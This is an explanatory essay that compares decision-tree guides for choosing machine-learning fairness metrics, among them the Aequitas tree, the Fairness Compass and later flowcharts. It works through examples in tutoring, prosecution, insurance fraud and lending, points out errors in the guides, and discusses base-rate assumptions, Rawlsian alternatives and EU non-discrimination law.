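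The earlier question about punishment and help is just as difficult here, because an inspection that burdens a landlord may help the tenants. Suppose A and B are instead two neighborhoods of rented homes, and the city is concerned with the tenants. The program finds 60% of the violations, so it reaches most of those in need. Among homes with violations, inspectors miss 40% in both neighborhoods, so the program passes on that comparison. Among homes that aren't inspected, 22.9% in A and 10% in B have violations, so it fails on that one. The same inspections can look unfair to landlords in B or to tenants in A, depending on which group the city considers.

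### Tutoring with too few places

For the assistive case, suppose a school predicts which students will fail a grade without help, and a flag means an offer of tutoring. Group A has 400 students who need tutoring and group B has 200. The school can afford only 50 places, so it flags the students with the highest risk scores. It flags 38 from A, of whom 32 need help, and 12 from B, of whom eight do.

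The school chooses to compare errors, classes the program as assistive, and says it can serve only a small fraction of students. These choices lead to recall, the share of students in need who get a place. Recall is 32 / 400 = 8% in group A and 8 / 200 = 4% in group B. The ratio is 0.50, so the program fails. The branch uses recall because a program that can't serve everyone can at least serve people in proportion to each group's share of the need.

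The other assistive metrics work badly with so few places. As in the earlier audit of preventive help, the false omission rate stays close to each group's base rate, at 38.3% in A and 19.4% in B, and no allocation of the 50 places could make it pass. The false negative rate passes easily, at 92% in A and 96% in B (a ratio of 1.04), even though a student in need is twice as likely to get help in A. Reporting errors instead of successes again hides the gap, which is why the tree uses recall here.

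A budget for 500 places changes the answer about reach, and with it both the metric and the result. The school could then offer tutoring to everyone flagged in the original example and reach 60% of the students in need. The user now also has to say whose errors matter. If the concern is students who need help, the program passes, because the false negative rate is 40% in both groups. If it is students who are turned away, the program fails, because the false omission rate is 22.9% in A and 10% in B. If it is everyone in the group, the program also fails, because the school misses 16% of A and 8% of B.

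### The Los Angeles case

The branch for small programs came out of a project for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which wanted to prepare individual plans, such as treatment or a conditional plea agreement, for people likely to be charged with another misdemeanor. Its staff could prepare about 150 plans. A plan would take effect only if the person was charged again, so a false positive wasted staff time but did the person little harm.

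On January 1, 2017, the model covered 415,614 people, and 18,374 of them had a new case or jail booking within six months. Even a perfect list of 150 people would have reached only 0.8% of them. The program seems to be the one that Saleiro and colleagues earlier judged by the false omission rate, which gave the misleading result described above. Rodolfa and colleagues rejected that metric as not meaningful for such a small program and used recall instead.

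Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 (72.7%) did return. Recall was similar for Black and white people, but Hispanic people made up a far smaller share of the list than of the people in need. Rodolfa and colleagues corrected this by using a different score threshold for each group. Equalizing recall within a list of 150 lowered precision to 70.7%, or about three fewer correct choices. Alternatively, the office could keep everyone on the original list and add people from the underrepresented groups, which would take 218 places.

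After choosing recall as its metric, the office still had to choose between two targets. Equal recall would spread the benefit in proportion to need and leave existing gaps in reoffending roughly as they were. Setting recall in proportion to each group's base rate would let groups with more repeat cases improve faster. This second target meant recall of 1.04% for Black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for white people, and would require 228 places if nobody lost one. With only 150 places, equal recall would help fewer Black people than the original list did, while the proportional target would help about the same number. Both targets assume that the program works equally well for every group.

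In the tutoring example, recall is 8% for group A and 4% for group B, which is far from meeting a target of equal recall. But group A's base rate is twice group B's, so the same allocation meets the proportional target exactly. Two schools could therefore answer every question in the tree the same way and still disagree about whether to change the allocation.

### Singapore's adaptation

The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains an AI testing toolkit started by Singapore's government, adapted the tree for beginners. In its version, users name a favorable resource, such as bail or a low interest rate, and say who is qualified to receive it, instead of choosing between punishment and help. For bail, the qualified people would be those who won't reoffend. This avoids some confusion about what "positive" means, since the resource is always something people want.

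Users then answer three questions. They choose between equal representation, wrong predictions and correct predictions, say whether they care more about qualified or unqualified people getting or missing the opportunity, and say whether the decision depends heavily on the model. In the foundation's hiring example, the user chooses correct predictions, cares more about qualified people getting the opportunity, and answers no to the third question because a person reviews each application. These answers lead to equal true positive rates.

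The last answer determines whether the metric's denominator is the number of people who are actually qualified or the number the model selects. If the employer relied heavily on the model, the hiring case would end at equal precision. In the running example, the ratio would then fall from 1.00 to 0.75, which changes the result from a pass to a fail. The last question is weaker than the one it replaces, because how closely a manager follows the model has little bearing on whether fairness is owed to all qualified applicants or to the ones selected.

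The guide also swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. It defines the false negative rate as the share of errors among people who are actually negative, and the false positive rate as the share among people who are actually positive. A beginner who followed the tree correctly but computed either rate from these definitions would measure the wrong error.

The toolkit itself lets users pursue up to three ideas of fairness at once. The AI Verify Foundation has them write down their reasons at each step, which leaves a record that others can challenge.

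### What the tree is for and who should answer

In *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, a set of workshop slides, the tree's creators, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023), call the tree a starting point for a conversation between machine learning experts, policymakers and the people affected by the decisions. Rodolfa and colleagues add that it is often worth looking at several metrics, and that weighing fairness against cost is a matter of "policy and judgment". In Los Angeles, the data scientists and the City Attorney's staff discussed these choices in a series of detailed conversations.

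Some of the answers come from outside the data science team. In the policy projects covered by *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), the partner organization's resources determined how many people the program could reach, and the priorities of policymakers and other stakeholders shaped the label and the choice of sensitive attribute.

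Before opening the tree, workshop participants considered the intervention from each person's position. They filled in a four-cell grid for people who do or don't need the intervention and do or don't get it, and marked who is helped or harmed in each cell. In the diabetes screening example, a patient who needs screening and misses it is harmed. Screening a patient who doesn't need it is roughly neutral for the patient but wastes the administrator's money. In the slides, the administrator therefore prioritizes the false positive rate and the patient prioritizes the false negative rate. If only administrators answer, the people most harmed by a missed screening have no say in the choice of metric.

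Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?*, an interactive pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University, is meant for community members as well as developers and policy practitioners. Users answer from their own perspective. If they can't decide on an answer, they explain why, pick one option and continue to a metric, then go back, try the other option and rank the two results. For example, a city official who can't decide whether to focus on landlords with no violations or landlords who get inspected would compare equal false positive rates with equal false discovery rates, and would have to say which the city would rather defend.

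## Longer flowcharts for choosing a metric, and where they disagree

The Aequitas tree has no question about whether the labels are reliable or whether base rates differ between groups. Three longer guides add questions about whether the data can be trusted, about legal or policy requirements, and about the model's scores or thresholds. Two of them also include a question about base rates. Each extra question is another point where two guides can lead to different metrics. An insurer that uses all four guides for one fraud screen ends up with several metrics, and the model in the running example passes, fails or can't be tested, depending on the metric.

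### The Fairness Compass

Ruf and Detyniecki, who work at the insurer AXA, designed the Fairness Compass as a decision tree with nine questions. The first six mostly determine whether a user should compare errors, and several can lead directly to the independence family of metrics, which includes demographic parity.

Users first check whether a law or an internal rule sets out to help a disadvantaged group, as when a university wants more students from poorer backgrounds. If so, only independence metrics remain. Only these users then choose between equal and proportional numbers, as on the representation branch of the Aequitas tree.

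The third question is whether base rates are equal across groups. If they are, or the user assumes that they should be, the choice again narrows to independence metrics. If they differ, the user decides whether the metric should reflect the difference. For a breast cancer diagnostic tool it should, since 99% of cases occur in women. A university might choose a metric that doesn't reflect a gap in entrance exam results if it attributes the gap to unequal opportunities.

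The next step is to check for ground truth, meaning an outcome that someone can measure or observe reliably. A biopsy shows whether a tumor is malignant, and people can label photographs of animals well enough. Reoffending is harder to observe because it lies in the future and the police may never discover it. Users without trustworthy ground truth should choose an independence metric, which doesn't need labels.

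The fifth question is about explaining variables, which are legitimate reasons for a gap between groups. For example, working hours could explain a gap in estimated salaries if one group works fewer hours. Users who accept such a variable can limit the comparison to people who are alike on it, which is called conditional statistical parity. The sixth question is about label bias, which can arise when labels record human judgments. Users should try to correct biased labels and use independence metrics if that fails.

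Users who get past these questions choose between precision and recall. Ruf and Detyniecki advise that fairness often depends on precision when a prediction leads to punishment, as in fraud screening, and often more on recall when it leads to help, as in lending. Choosing precision leads to the sufficiency family of metrics, and choosing recall leads to the separation family.

The eighth question is whether the model produces a score or a yes-or-no decision. A loan officer might prefer a score because it leaves room for judgment, while an automated advertising system may need only a decision. For scores, the sufficiency metric is calibration and the separation metric is balance, where people with the same label get the same average score in each group.

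The last question is which errors matter most. A face recognition system should have equally low false positive and false negative rates for all skin types. A job advertisement may reach unqualified men and women at different rates, as long as it reaches qualified men and women at the same rate.

In the online version, users can highlight their path and attach a reason to each answer. An insurer could publish the path and reasons, so a customer who disagreed with the metric could see which answer to dispute.

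### A diagram with warnings

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists 13 criteria for choosing a metric. Its guide covers more kinds of metric than the Compass does, including individual fairness and causal metrics as well as group metrics. A causal metric estimates whether the sensitive attribute influenced a prediction, for example whether a man would have received a different score had he been a woman. It requires a causal graph, which maps how the attributes affect one another.

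They call their guide a decision diagram because a path through it can collect several kinds of advice, while each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives a single answer. Rectangles mark recommended metrics, triangles mark metrics to avoid, and circles mark metrics that the user must not use. Users may safely use any metric that doesn't appear on their path.

The first question is whether the legal claim is disparate treatment or disparate impact. In American law, disparate treatment means that a decision used the sensitive attribute, directly or through a proxy. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harmed one group disproportionately. A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment usually needs more than a statistical gap, so choosing disparate treatment leads to causal metrics.

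The disparate impact branch leads to a question about three problems that group metrics handle badly: masking, in which a decision maker deliberately games the metric; intersectionality, as when a model treats Black women badly but not Black people or women overall; and representation bias, in which the data contain too few people from some group. If the user suspects any of these, the flowchart leads to individual fairness, provided the measurements are sound.

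Users without these problems check whether a law or an organization's own standard requires equal selection. If so, they choose demographic parity. If not, they still choose it when historical or measurement bias affects the labels. When the labels are reliable, they are warned against it, because it could make a fair system look unfair. Makhlouf and colleagues' example of reliable labels is police stops, where a search shows whether the person was carrying anything illegal.

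The remaining questions choose among metrics that use the labels:

- Does fairness depend more on precision or recall?
- Is the threshold fixed, or does it move? A lender's cutoff may change with the economy, in which case calibration is safer than a metric tied to one threshold.
- Do false positives or false negatives matter more?
- For some score metrics, does the user care more about people who have the outcome or people who don't?

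Makhlouf and colleagues trace one path in full, for a user with a disparate impact claim, no required standard, reliable labels and no suspected bias. This user chooses to focus on precision and false positives, with a fixed threshold, so the recommended metric is predictive parity. For this path, Makhlouf and colleagues prohibit equal opportunity, which ignores false positives, and negative predictive parity, which requires negative predictions to be right equally often in each group. They also warn against demographic parity but leave individual fairness open.

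They caution that the diagram can mislead people who read it too categorically, and that the question about precision and recall is often hard to answer. Marking one branch as the default would help undecided users, but they think it could often lead to a poor choice.

### The twelve-criterion flowchart

Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, wrote partly for organizations that have to comply with AI regulation. They point out that the EU's AI Act has requirements related to bias and fairness but defines neither term. Their flowchart has twelve criteria:

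| Question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the concern the data or the predictions? | Data calls for causal metrics; the flowchart covers only predictions |
| Does the model classify, predict a number or generate content? | A predicted number leads to individual fairness; generative models are out of scope |
| Might the data be biased? | If so, use group metrics; if not, individual fairness is suitable |
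| Can the user measure how similar two people are? | Individual fairness requires it |
| Does a law or policy require equity? | If so, use demographic parity |
| Is the output a score or a yes-or-no decision? | Determines which set of metrics is available |
| Is the threshold fixed? | If it moves, use metrics for scores |
| Are base rates equal? | If not, switch from decisions to scores |
| Does precision or recall matter more? | Precision leads to predictive parity or calibration; recall leads to equalized odds or related metrics |
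| Do false positives or false negatives matter more? | False positives lead to predictive equality or equal precision; false negatives lead to equal opportunity or negative predictive parity |
| Does the positive or the negative class matter more? | Determines whose average scores to compare |
| Are positive and negative outcomes equally common? | Determines which summary of accuracy to use |

Barr and colleagues work through three cases. For résumé screening, they assume that the law requires equity, so they arrive at demographic parity. For a filter for political spam, they arrive at equal accuracy. For a model that predicts reoffending, they arrive at equal AUC, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a random person who reoffends a higher score than a random person who does not.

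Agreement between this flowchart and the decision diagram is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barr and colleagues cite the journal version of the earlier survey, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2021), for six of their twelve criteria, including precision versus recall and false positives versus false negatives.

They also reviewed 21 recent studies that measured a model's fairness. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten used demographic parity and eight used equalized odds. Only three used predictive parity and two used calibration, the metrics that the longer guides recommend for the fraud case below. None of the 21 used an individual or causal metric.

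### One fraud screen, four guides

Suppose groups A and B in the running example are policyholders, and a flag sends a claim to an investigator. A flagged customer has to answer more questions and wait longer for the money. No law requires the insurer to flag both groups equally often. The insurer believes the difference in base rates is real, trusts its labels, uses a fixed threshold and worries more about wrongly suspecting customers than about missing fraud. The table records its answers, with one exception in the last column, explained below.

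| Question | Aequitas tree | Fairness Compass | Decision diagram | Twelve-criterion flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection | Not the concern; compare errors | No such policy | No such standard | No equity requirement |
| Legal claim | – | – | Disparate impact | – |
| Data | – | Labels reliable | Labels reliable, no bias suspected | Some bias suspected |
| Output | – | Yes or no | Fixed threshold | Yes or no, fixed threshold |
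| Base rates | – | Differ, and the metric should reflect this | – | Differ, so switch to scores |
| Harm or emphasis | Punitive | Punitive, so precision | Precision | Precision |
| Errors | Depends on whose errors matter | False positives | False positives | – |
| Metric | False positive rate, false discovery rate or false positive share | Predictive parity | Predictive parity | Calibration |
| Ratio, B to A | 1.00, 2.00 or 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Can't be calculated from flags alone |

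The Aequitas tree and the Compass differ in what follows the question about punishment. In the Aequitas tree, the insurer must still say whether it is more concerned about honest customers, flagged customers or everyone. In the Compass, the same answer to the punishment question leads to precision, which amounts to choosing the flagged customers. The model fails the precision test because 80% of flags are right in group A and only 60% in group B.

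An insurer more concerned about honest customers would want predictive equality, and the model meets it, with a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. But predictive equality belongs to the separation family, so it lies on the Compass's recall side, recall being the share of fraudsters the model catches. To reach the metric that protects honest customers, the insurer would have to answer that it cares more about catching fraudsters equally in both groups.

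The decision diagram has the same problem, and here it also conflicts with the text of its own paper. Makhlouf and colleagues write that predictive equality is more suitable than equal opportunity when the predicted outcome is undesirable for the person, as in firing or risk assessment. A fraud flag is such an outcome. Yet in their summary table they warn against predictive equality when the emphasis is on precision, and their diagram leads to predictive parity. The insurer's model satisfies predictive equality but not predictive parity, so whether it passes depends on which part of the paper the reader follows.

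The question about precision and recall causes this because the false positive rate can differ between groups even when precision or recall is equal. The last question in the Aequitas tree handles this better because it lets users choose directly between focusing on honest customers and focusing on flagged customers.

There is a practical argument for predictive parity, though. Makhlouf and colleagues observe that a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't compute metrics that need those outcomes. Insurers that pay some claims without investigation and cities that never inspect some landlords have the same problem, so they can calculate precision but not the false positive rate. These gaps are a reason to collect more data, but they don't make precision the fairer standard.

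The twelve-criterion flowchart diverges earlier, at the question about biased data. An insurer that trusted its data and could measure how similar two claims are would be sent to individual fairness. To stay with group metrics, it has to suspect some bias, which is why the insurer's answer changes in the table. But in the decision diagram, suspecting historical or measurement bias would lead to demographic parity. So an insurer that can measure similarity has to answer the bias question differently in the two guides to reach the precision question in both.

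The next split depends on base rates, which differ between the groups (40% and 20%), so the insurer must judge the model's scores instead of its flags. Emphasizing precision then leads to calibration as the metric. The running example doesn't include scores, so it's unknown whether the model is calibrated. A calibrated model with a threshold of 50% could produce exactly these flags if the flagged claims had average scores of 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The model could therefore pass the flowchart's test and fail predictive parity.

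Ruf and Detyniecki call their application of the Compass to fraud a thought experiment, and accept that other people could choose a different metric for the same case.

### Opposite advice about base rates

The Compass and the twelve-criterion flowchart use base rates in nearly opposite ways. The Compass allows error metrics only when base rates are unequal, whereas the flowchart allows metrics based on yes-or-no errors only when base rates are equal.

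Barr and colleagues support their rule with an example from a 2023 paper by Grant. In the example, professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A tool that rates every professional as high risk and every amateur as low risk has a false positive rate of 53% in the first group and 1% in the second. The tool applies the same sensible rule to everyone, so the gap comes entirely from the different mix of professionals and amateurs in each group.

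The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove a model is biased. But Barr and colleagues go further and write that metrics based on the confusion matrix require equal base rates. The running example is a counterexample because it satisfies equalized odds exactly even though its base rates differ.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that switching to scores doesn't remove the effect of base rates either. Suppose the insurer's model gives every flagged claim a score of 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and every other claim a score of 22.9% in A and 10% in B. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but fraudulent claims have an average score of 57% in group A and 40% in group B, a ratio of 0.70. The model therefore fails balance for the positive class, one of the score metrics in the flowchart.

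The Compass's rule has a different weakness, which can be seen in Ruf and Detyniecki's own invented fraud data. The base rates for men and women are equal, so a user who follows the Compass must choose an independence metric. The model flags 31% of men's claims and 38% of women's, a ratio of 1.23, which passes the Aequitas test for demographic parity.

But the same model wrongly flags women's legitimate claims twice as often as men's, a gap that barely shows up in demographic parity. Errors are easiest to compare when base rates are equal, because the main conflicts between the metric families disappear. The Compass should let users with equal base rates and good labels go on to the error metrics.

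### Opposite advice about biased labels

The guides also disagree about what to do when the labels may be biased. The Compass and the decision diagram direct users to demographic parity instead of metrics that use the labels. Barr and colleagues recommend group metrics for biased data, because these compare predictions with labels, whereas individual fairness compares predictions only with the model's inputs.

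That comparison helps only if the labels are right. Suppose the insurer's investigators wrongly recorded 100 honest claims in group A as fraudulent, and the model had flagged 60 of them. With correct labels, group A would have 180 true positives and 120 false positives. Its precision would be 60%, the same as group B's, but its false positive rate would be 17%, compared with 10% in group B. The model would pass predictive parity and fail predictive equality, the reverse of the original result.

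Barr and colleagues' reoffending example has this problem. They assume that the data are biased because the police have arrested members of disadvantaged groups at higher rates, but their flowchart leads to equal AUC, which is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. For the same problem with arrest data, Makhlouf and colleagues recommend demographic parity in one passage, but elsewhere they call predictive equality acceptable for criminal risk assessment.

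When there is good reason to distrust the labels, the advice to avoid them is more defensible, even though careless selection can still satisfy demographic parity. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that their flowchart may not capture bias in the dataset, and suggest using causal metrics as well.

### Errors inside the guides

Some of the guides' advice is simply wrong or contradicts itself. The clearest mathematical error is a proposition in which Makhlouf and colleagues state that any model satisfying equalized odds also has equal overall accuracy in both groups. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, (TP + TN) / n. In terms of the base rate p, it is

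Accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

The running example satisfies equalized odds, but this formula gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 78% for group A and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84% for group B. Group B's accuracy is higher because the model is better at classifying people without the outcome, and group B has a larger share of them. The accuracies would be equal only if the groups had the same base rate or the model classified people with and without the outcome equally well.

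The same proposition makes this claim for full sufficiency, where it is also false. Suppose that in both groups, positive predictions are right 80% of the time and negative ones 90% of the time. If the model flags half of one group and a fifth of the other, its accuracy is 85% in the first and 88% in the second. A user who relied on the proposition might skip an accuracy check that the model would fail.

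The second error concerns child protection. Makhlouf and colleagues list child maltreatment screening among the uses that depend on precision, because a positive prediction can put a child in foster care. That points to predictive parity, which ignores false negatives. In the next part of the paper, they say a false negative is more damaging here than a false positive, because it leaves a child at risk, while a false positive leads to a useless intervention. By their own rule, predictive parity isn't sufficient when fairness depends on false negatives, as it does here.

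The two passages seem to be about different interventions. A false positive is very serious if a flag means removing a child from home, but much less so if it means a visit from a social worker. An agency that followed the list of examples without noticing this difference could choose a metric that doesn't count the children its model misses. Both errors are in a revision of the preprint that cites a web page dated 2022, so they were still in the text after the journal article came out.

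Lending also appears on both sides. Makhlouf and colleagues first say that lending depends on recall, which leads to equal opportunity, and later use it to illustrate predictive parity because the lender can't observe rejected applicants. Both points are reasonable, but the diagram doesn't separate the question of what would be fair from the question of what a lender can measure.

The other two guides also contain mistakes. Ruf and Detyniecki write that calibration would give men and women equal chances of having a legitimate claim investigated, but that describes equal false positive rates. Calibration and equal false positive rates coincide in their example only because the base rates are equal and they matched all the other rates too.

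Equal accuracy doesn't ensure equal precision or equal recall, although Barr and colleagues recommend it for users who care about both, on the grounds that it incorporates both. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a hiring model is right about 62.5% of women and the same share of men, but its precision is 100% for women and 40% for men, and its recall is 57% for women and 100% for men.

Guides can give correct formulas and still use the same name for different metrics. Barr and colleagues define predictive parity as equal precision and equal negative predictive value, while the other guides require only equal precision. A model could therefore satisfy predictive parity in the Compass but fail it in Barr and colleagues' flowchart.

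Makhlouf et al. and Barr et al. also misstate the four-fifths rule from American employment law. They describe it as a ban on selection rates that differ by more than 20%, but a ratio below four-fifths is only initial evidence of discrimination. In both guides, a legal requirement of this kind leads the user straight to demographic parity, skipping every later question about errors.

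## Whether answering a guide's questions settles the choice

Suppose someone corrected all of these errors and published a flowchart with no mistakes in it. An insurer that answered every question honestly could treat the resulting metric as settled only if four things were true:

1. Each question has an answer.
2. The person using the guide can find out what the answer is.
3. The answers lead to one metric, and it is the right one.
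4. That person is entitled to answer on behalf of everyone the model affects.

Guide makers usually claim less than this. Aequitas, for example, presents its tree as a starting point for a conversation. But a user who stops at the recommended metric is relying on all four.

### Questions that look factual

Some of a guide's questions have answers that anyone can check. *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) uses the example of an AI-based rapid test for Covid-19, with people under 60 and people over 60 as the groups. One question is whether reliable labels exist. They do, because a PCR test can detect the virus with high accuracy, and a skeptic can look up its accuracy.

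The question about base rates is much harder, although it looks just as factual. Anyone with the data can compare the recorded rates, but what matters for fairness is whether the record reflects the world. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the traits a decision maker cares about from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might want students with grit, for instance, but all it can see is a score from a survey about grit. Nobody can observe the trait directly, so the college has to assume something about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposed assumptions:

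- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements match the true traits closely. A college that assumes this takes grades and test scores at face value.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true traits. A college that assumes this puts a gap in test scores down to something other than ability, such as culturally loaded exam questions.

The data often can't show which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of arrest rates, which may differ between groups even if offending rates don't. Suppose groups A and B in the running example are defendants, and the label is whether the police arrested them again. The recorded rates are 40% for A and 20% for B. These may be the true reoffending rates, or 40% of each group may have reoffended and the police caught only half of the reoffenders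 in B.

The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. If the labels are right, the model satisfies equalized odds. But if the police missed 200 reoffenders in B, and the model flagged 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else in B who wasn't arrested, then it flagged 140 of the group's 400 reoffenders, or 35%, compared with 60% in A. Evidence from outside the dataset, such as surveys in which people report their own offenses, could narrow the possibilities, but an analyst with only the audit table has to guess.

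A wrong guess about whether measured differences between groups are real can make decisions unfair. Friedler and colleagues prove that giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination if the groups really are equal. If they aren't, the same policy gives members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group. Treating biased measurements as accurate carries the bias into the decisions.

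Both assumptions can also be partly wrong. Friedler and colleagues point out that biased measurement can widen a gap that already exists. If the true reoffending rates were 40% and 30%, half of the recorded gap would be real, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be a good answer when a guide asks whether base rates differ for legitimate reasons.

### Facts and values in one answer

Better data wouldn't settle every disagreement, because "we're all equal" can be a policy as well as a factual belief. A college might accept that one group arrives less prepared, but hold that the difference comes from bad neighborhood schools and shouldn't count against applicants. Friedler and colleagues treat the policy and the belief as a single assumption because they have the same mathematical effect. The Compass also combines them, since its users go on to independence metrics if base rates are equal or if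 they assume base rates should be equal.

Combining the claim that two groups of students are equally prepared with the claim that the college should ignore any difference in preparation doesn't harm the calculation. It does harm the debate that follows, because evidence about students' preparation could refute only the first claim.

A college's answer about base rates depends largely on when it thinks it should measure people. It might select for achievement at the time of admission, for the potential applicants had at birth, or for the ability they would have had if they had all grown up in the same social class. Admissions officers with different aims could agree about every fact and still give different answers.

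*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the disagreement over whether to trust the data matters more than the choice between individual and group metrics. Someone who trusts the data can express that trust with either kind of metric, by comparing individuals on their recorded features or by requiring equal calibration across groups. If that is right, the twelve-criterion flowchart is wrong to direct people who trust their data toward individual fairness and people who suspect bias toward group metrics.

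Defenders of the guides can accept nearly all of this. Friedler and colleagues themselves want people to state their assumptions more openly, and a flowchart makes users do that. This defense is reasonable, but it weakens the recommendation. The recommended metric is then right for people who share the user's assumptions, and someone who rejects them can reject the metric without being wrong about the data.

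### Whether the branches end in the right place

The branches of a decision tree may be wrong even if a user can defend every answer. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that a decision tree needs a substantive theory of fairness behind it, an account of what fairness requires and why. Users need such a theory to justify their answers and to check that the metric they reach does what they intended.

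Buijsman's example is a bank that uses the Compass for loan decisions. The bank wants to help underprivileged groups get credit, so it answers that it has a policy of supporting them and that numbers should be proportional. These answers lead to demographic parity. But Buijsman cites simulations by Liu and colleagues in which demographic parity harmed the group it was meant to help. To equalize approval rates, the bank made more loans that people in that group couldn't afford. They defaulted more often, and their finances got worse.

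Buijsman considers the reply that the bank gave the wrong answers. It could have answered that it had no such policy, that it has reliable labels because it learns who defaults, and that it cares most about recall and false positives. Those answers lead to predictive equality, which Buijsman thinks would prevent the harm. But the bank's original aim was sensible, and nothing on its original path indicated the danger.

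Hertweck and Heitz suggest conditions that would have helped. They would enforce demographic parity only if unjust circumstances caused the differences between groups and if the policy at least doesn't harm the group that is already worse off. A guide could turn the second condition into a question, but the bank would have to forecast how its loans would affect borrowers to answer it.

### Buijsman's alternative

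Buijsman takes his theory from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that people should have a fair chance at jobs and other positions in society, whatever their background. Other inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the people who are worst off, which Rawls called the difference principle. Buijsman turns this into a procedure:

1. Decide whether the model controls access to positions in society, as in hiring and education. If it does, use demographic parity or a conditional version of it, and accept some loss of accuracy.
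2. If it doesn't, work out which kind of error most affects the welfare of the worst-off, and use the metric that tracks it.
3. When fairness and accuracy conflict, choose the model that leaves the worst-off with the highest absolute level of welfare.

Buijsman applies this to a study of mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. A method for reducing bias cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 percentage points to 1.46. The number of loans to Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while the average loan to them fell from about $258,000 to $164,000. The overall false positive rate, which here measures loans to people who can't repay them, rose by 362%.

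Under the difference principle, the smaller gap isn't enough to justify the new model; the extra loans must have left Black applicants better off. Suppose an affordable loan improves a borrower's position by one unit and an unaffordable one worsens it by two. The 7,772 extra loans would then help the group only if fewer than a third of them were unaffordable. The study didn't report that share, so we can't tell whether the new model satisfies the principle, though Buijsman thinks a net loss is plausible.

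The procedure offers reasons that the Compass doesn't, but it also has gaps. If unaffordable loans do the most damage to the worst-off, the difference principle favors making fewer such loans. Buijsman instead concludes that the metric to track is equal false positive rates, but a bank could equalize those rates by making more unaffordable loans to everyone else, without helping the worst-off.

The procedure can also lead to two metrics for the same model. Buijsman applies the difference principle to a tool for diagnosing lung cancer. He chooses equal false negative rates because he expects missed cancers to do more harm than false alarms, though he calls this speculation. But he accepts that health may be so basic to people's opportunities that the rule for jobs and education should apply instead, which would lead to demographic parity. If the running example were a diagnostic tool, it would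 have equal false negative rates, at 40% in both groups, but fail demographic parity, with a ratio of 0.67.

Rawls's theory is also only one of many. Buijsman discusses a method by Loi and Christen that scores each model on six moral principles and weights the scores by how likely the user thinks each principle is to be true. He objects that nobody has a principled way to set the weights. The criticism is fair, but relying on Rawls alone amounts to giving one theory a weight of 100%. Buijsman presents his proposal as a first step and hopes others will do the same for rival theories.

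Experts don't seem close to agreeing on the branches of these guides. In 2021, Ruf and Detyniecki expected "robust and actionable solutions soon" and built their proposal on the assumption that a commonly accepted tree exists. Barr and colleagues' flowchart, which appeared three years later, treats base rates in nearly the opposite way to the Compass. Eventual agreement would make the guides consistent, but people could still reasonably ask whether the shared branches were right.

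### Whether European law can supply the answer

A data scientist who decides that a gap in base rates reflects injustice is making that judgment for other people, without the authority to do so. The law might provide that authority. If a statute or court fixed the metric, the data scientist would only have to comply.

EU law doesn't provide a metric. It prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it, but can rarely justify direct discrimination.

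Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, write that the law "is not a decision tree" because courts reason about each case as a whole and their interpretations change over time. They illustrate this with a résumé-screening model that Amazon was developing in 2017, which penalized signs that an applicant was a woman, such as attendance at a women's college. Amazon says it never used the model, so Weerts and colleagues consider what would have happened if an employer had used it in the EU.

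It's unclear whether this would count as direct or indirect discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that treating someone worse because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. But it didn't consider a person's country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. A court could reasonably decide either way about attendance at a women's college, and the employer's chance of justifying the model depends heavily on that decision.

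If a court treated a case as indirect discrimination, it would have to decide without a fixed threshold whether the disadvantage was large enough. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met an employment requirement, and the Court said this didn't appear to show a considerable difference. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which passes the Aequitas test. But if we compare the rates of failing to meet the requirement, 31.1% for women and 22.6% for men, the ratio is 1.38, which doesn't pass.

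The employer could then argue that the model was accurate and therefore justified. How good this defense is depends on why Amazon had hired mostly men, so the question about base rates comes up again in court. If past managers underrated women, the labels are biased, and a model that predicts them accurately repeats the managers' mistakes. If society discouraged women from technical careers, the labels may be accurate but reflect an injustice.

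Judges also consider who bears the disadvantage. In a case about cuts to large pensions, an adviser to the Court accepted that the cuts might affect more men than women. But she attributed this to men's higher pay and more senior jobs, and reasoned that the employer needed less justification because the cuts didn't make existing inequality worse. The Aequitas test would give the same result for a gap of the same size, whichever sex it affected.

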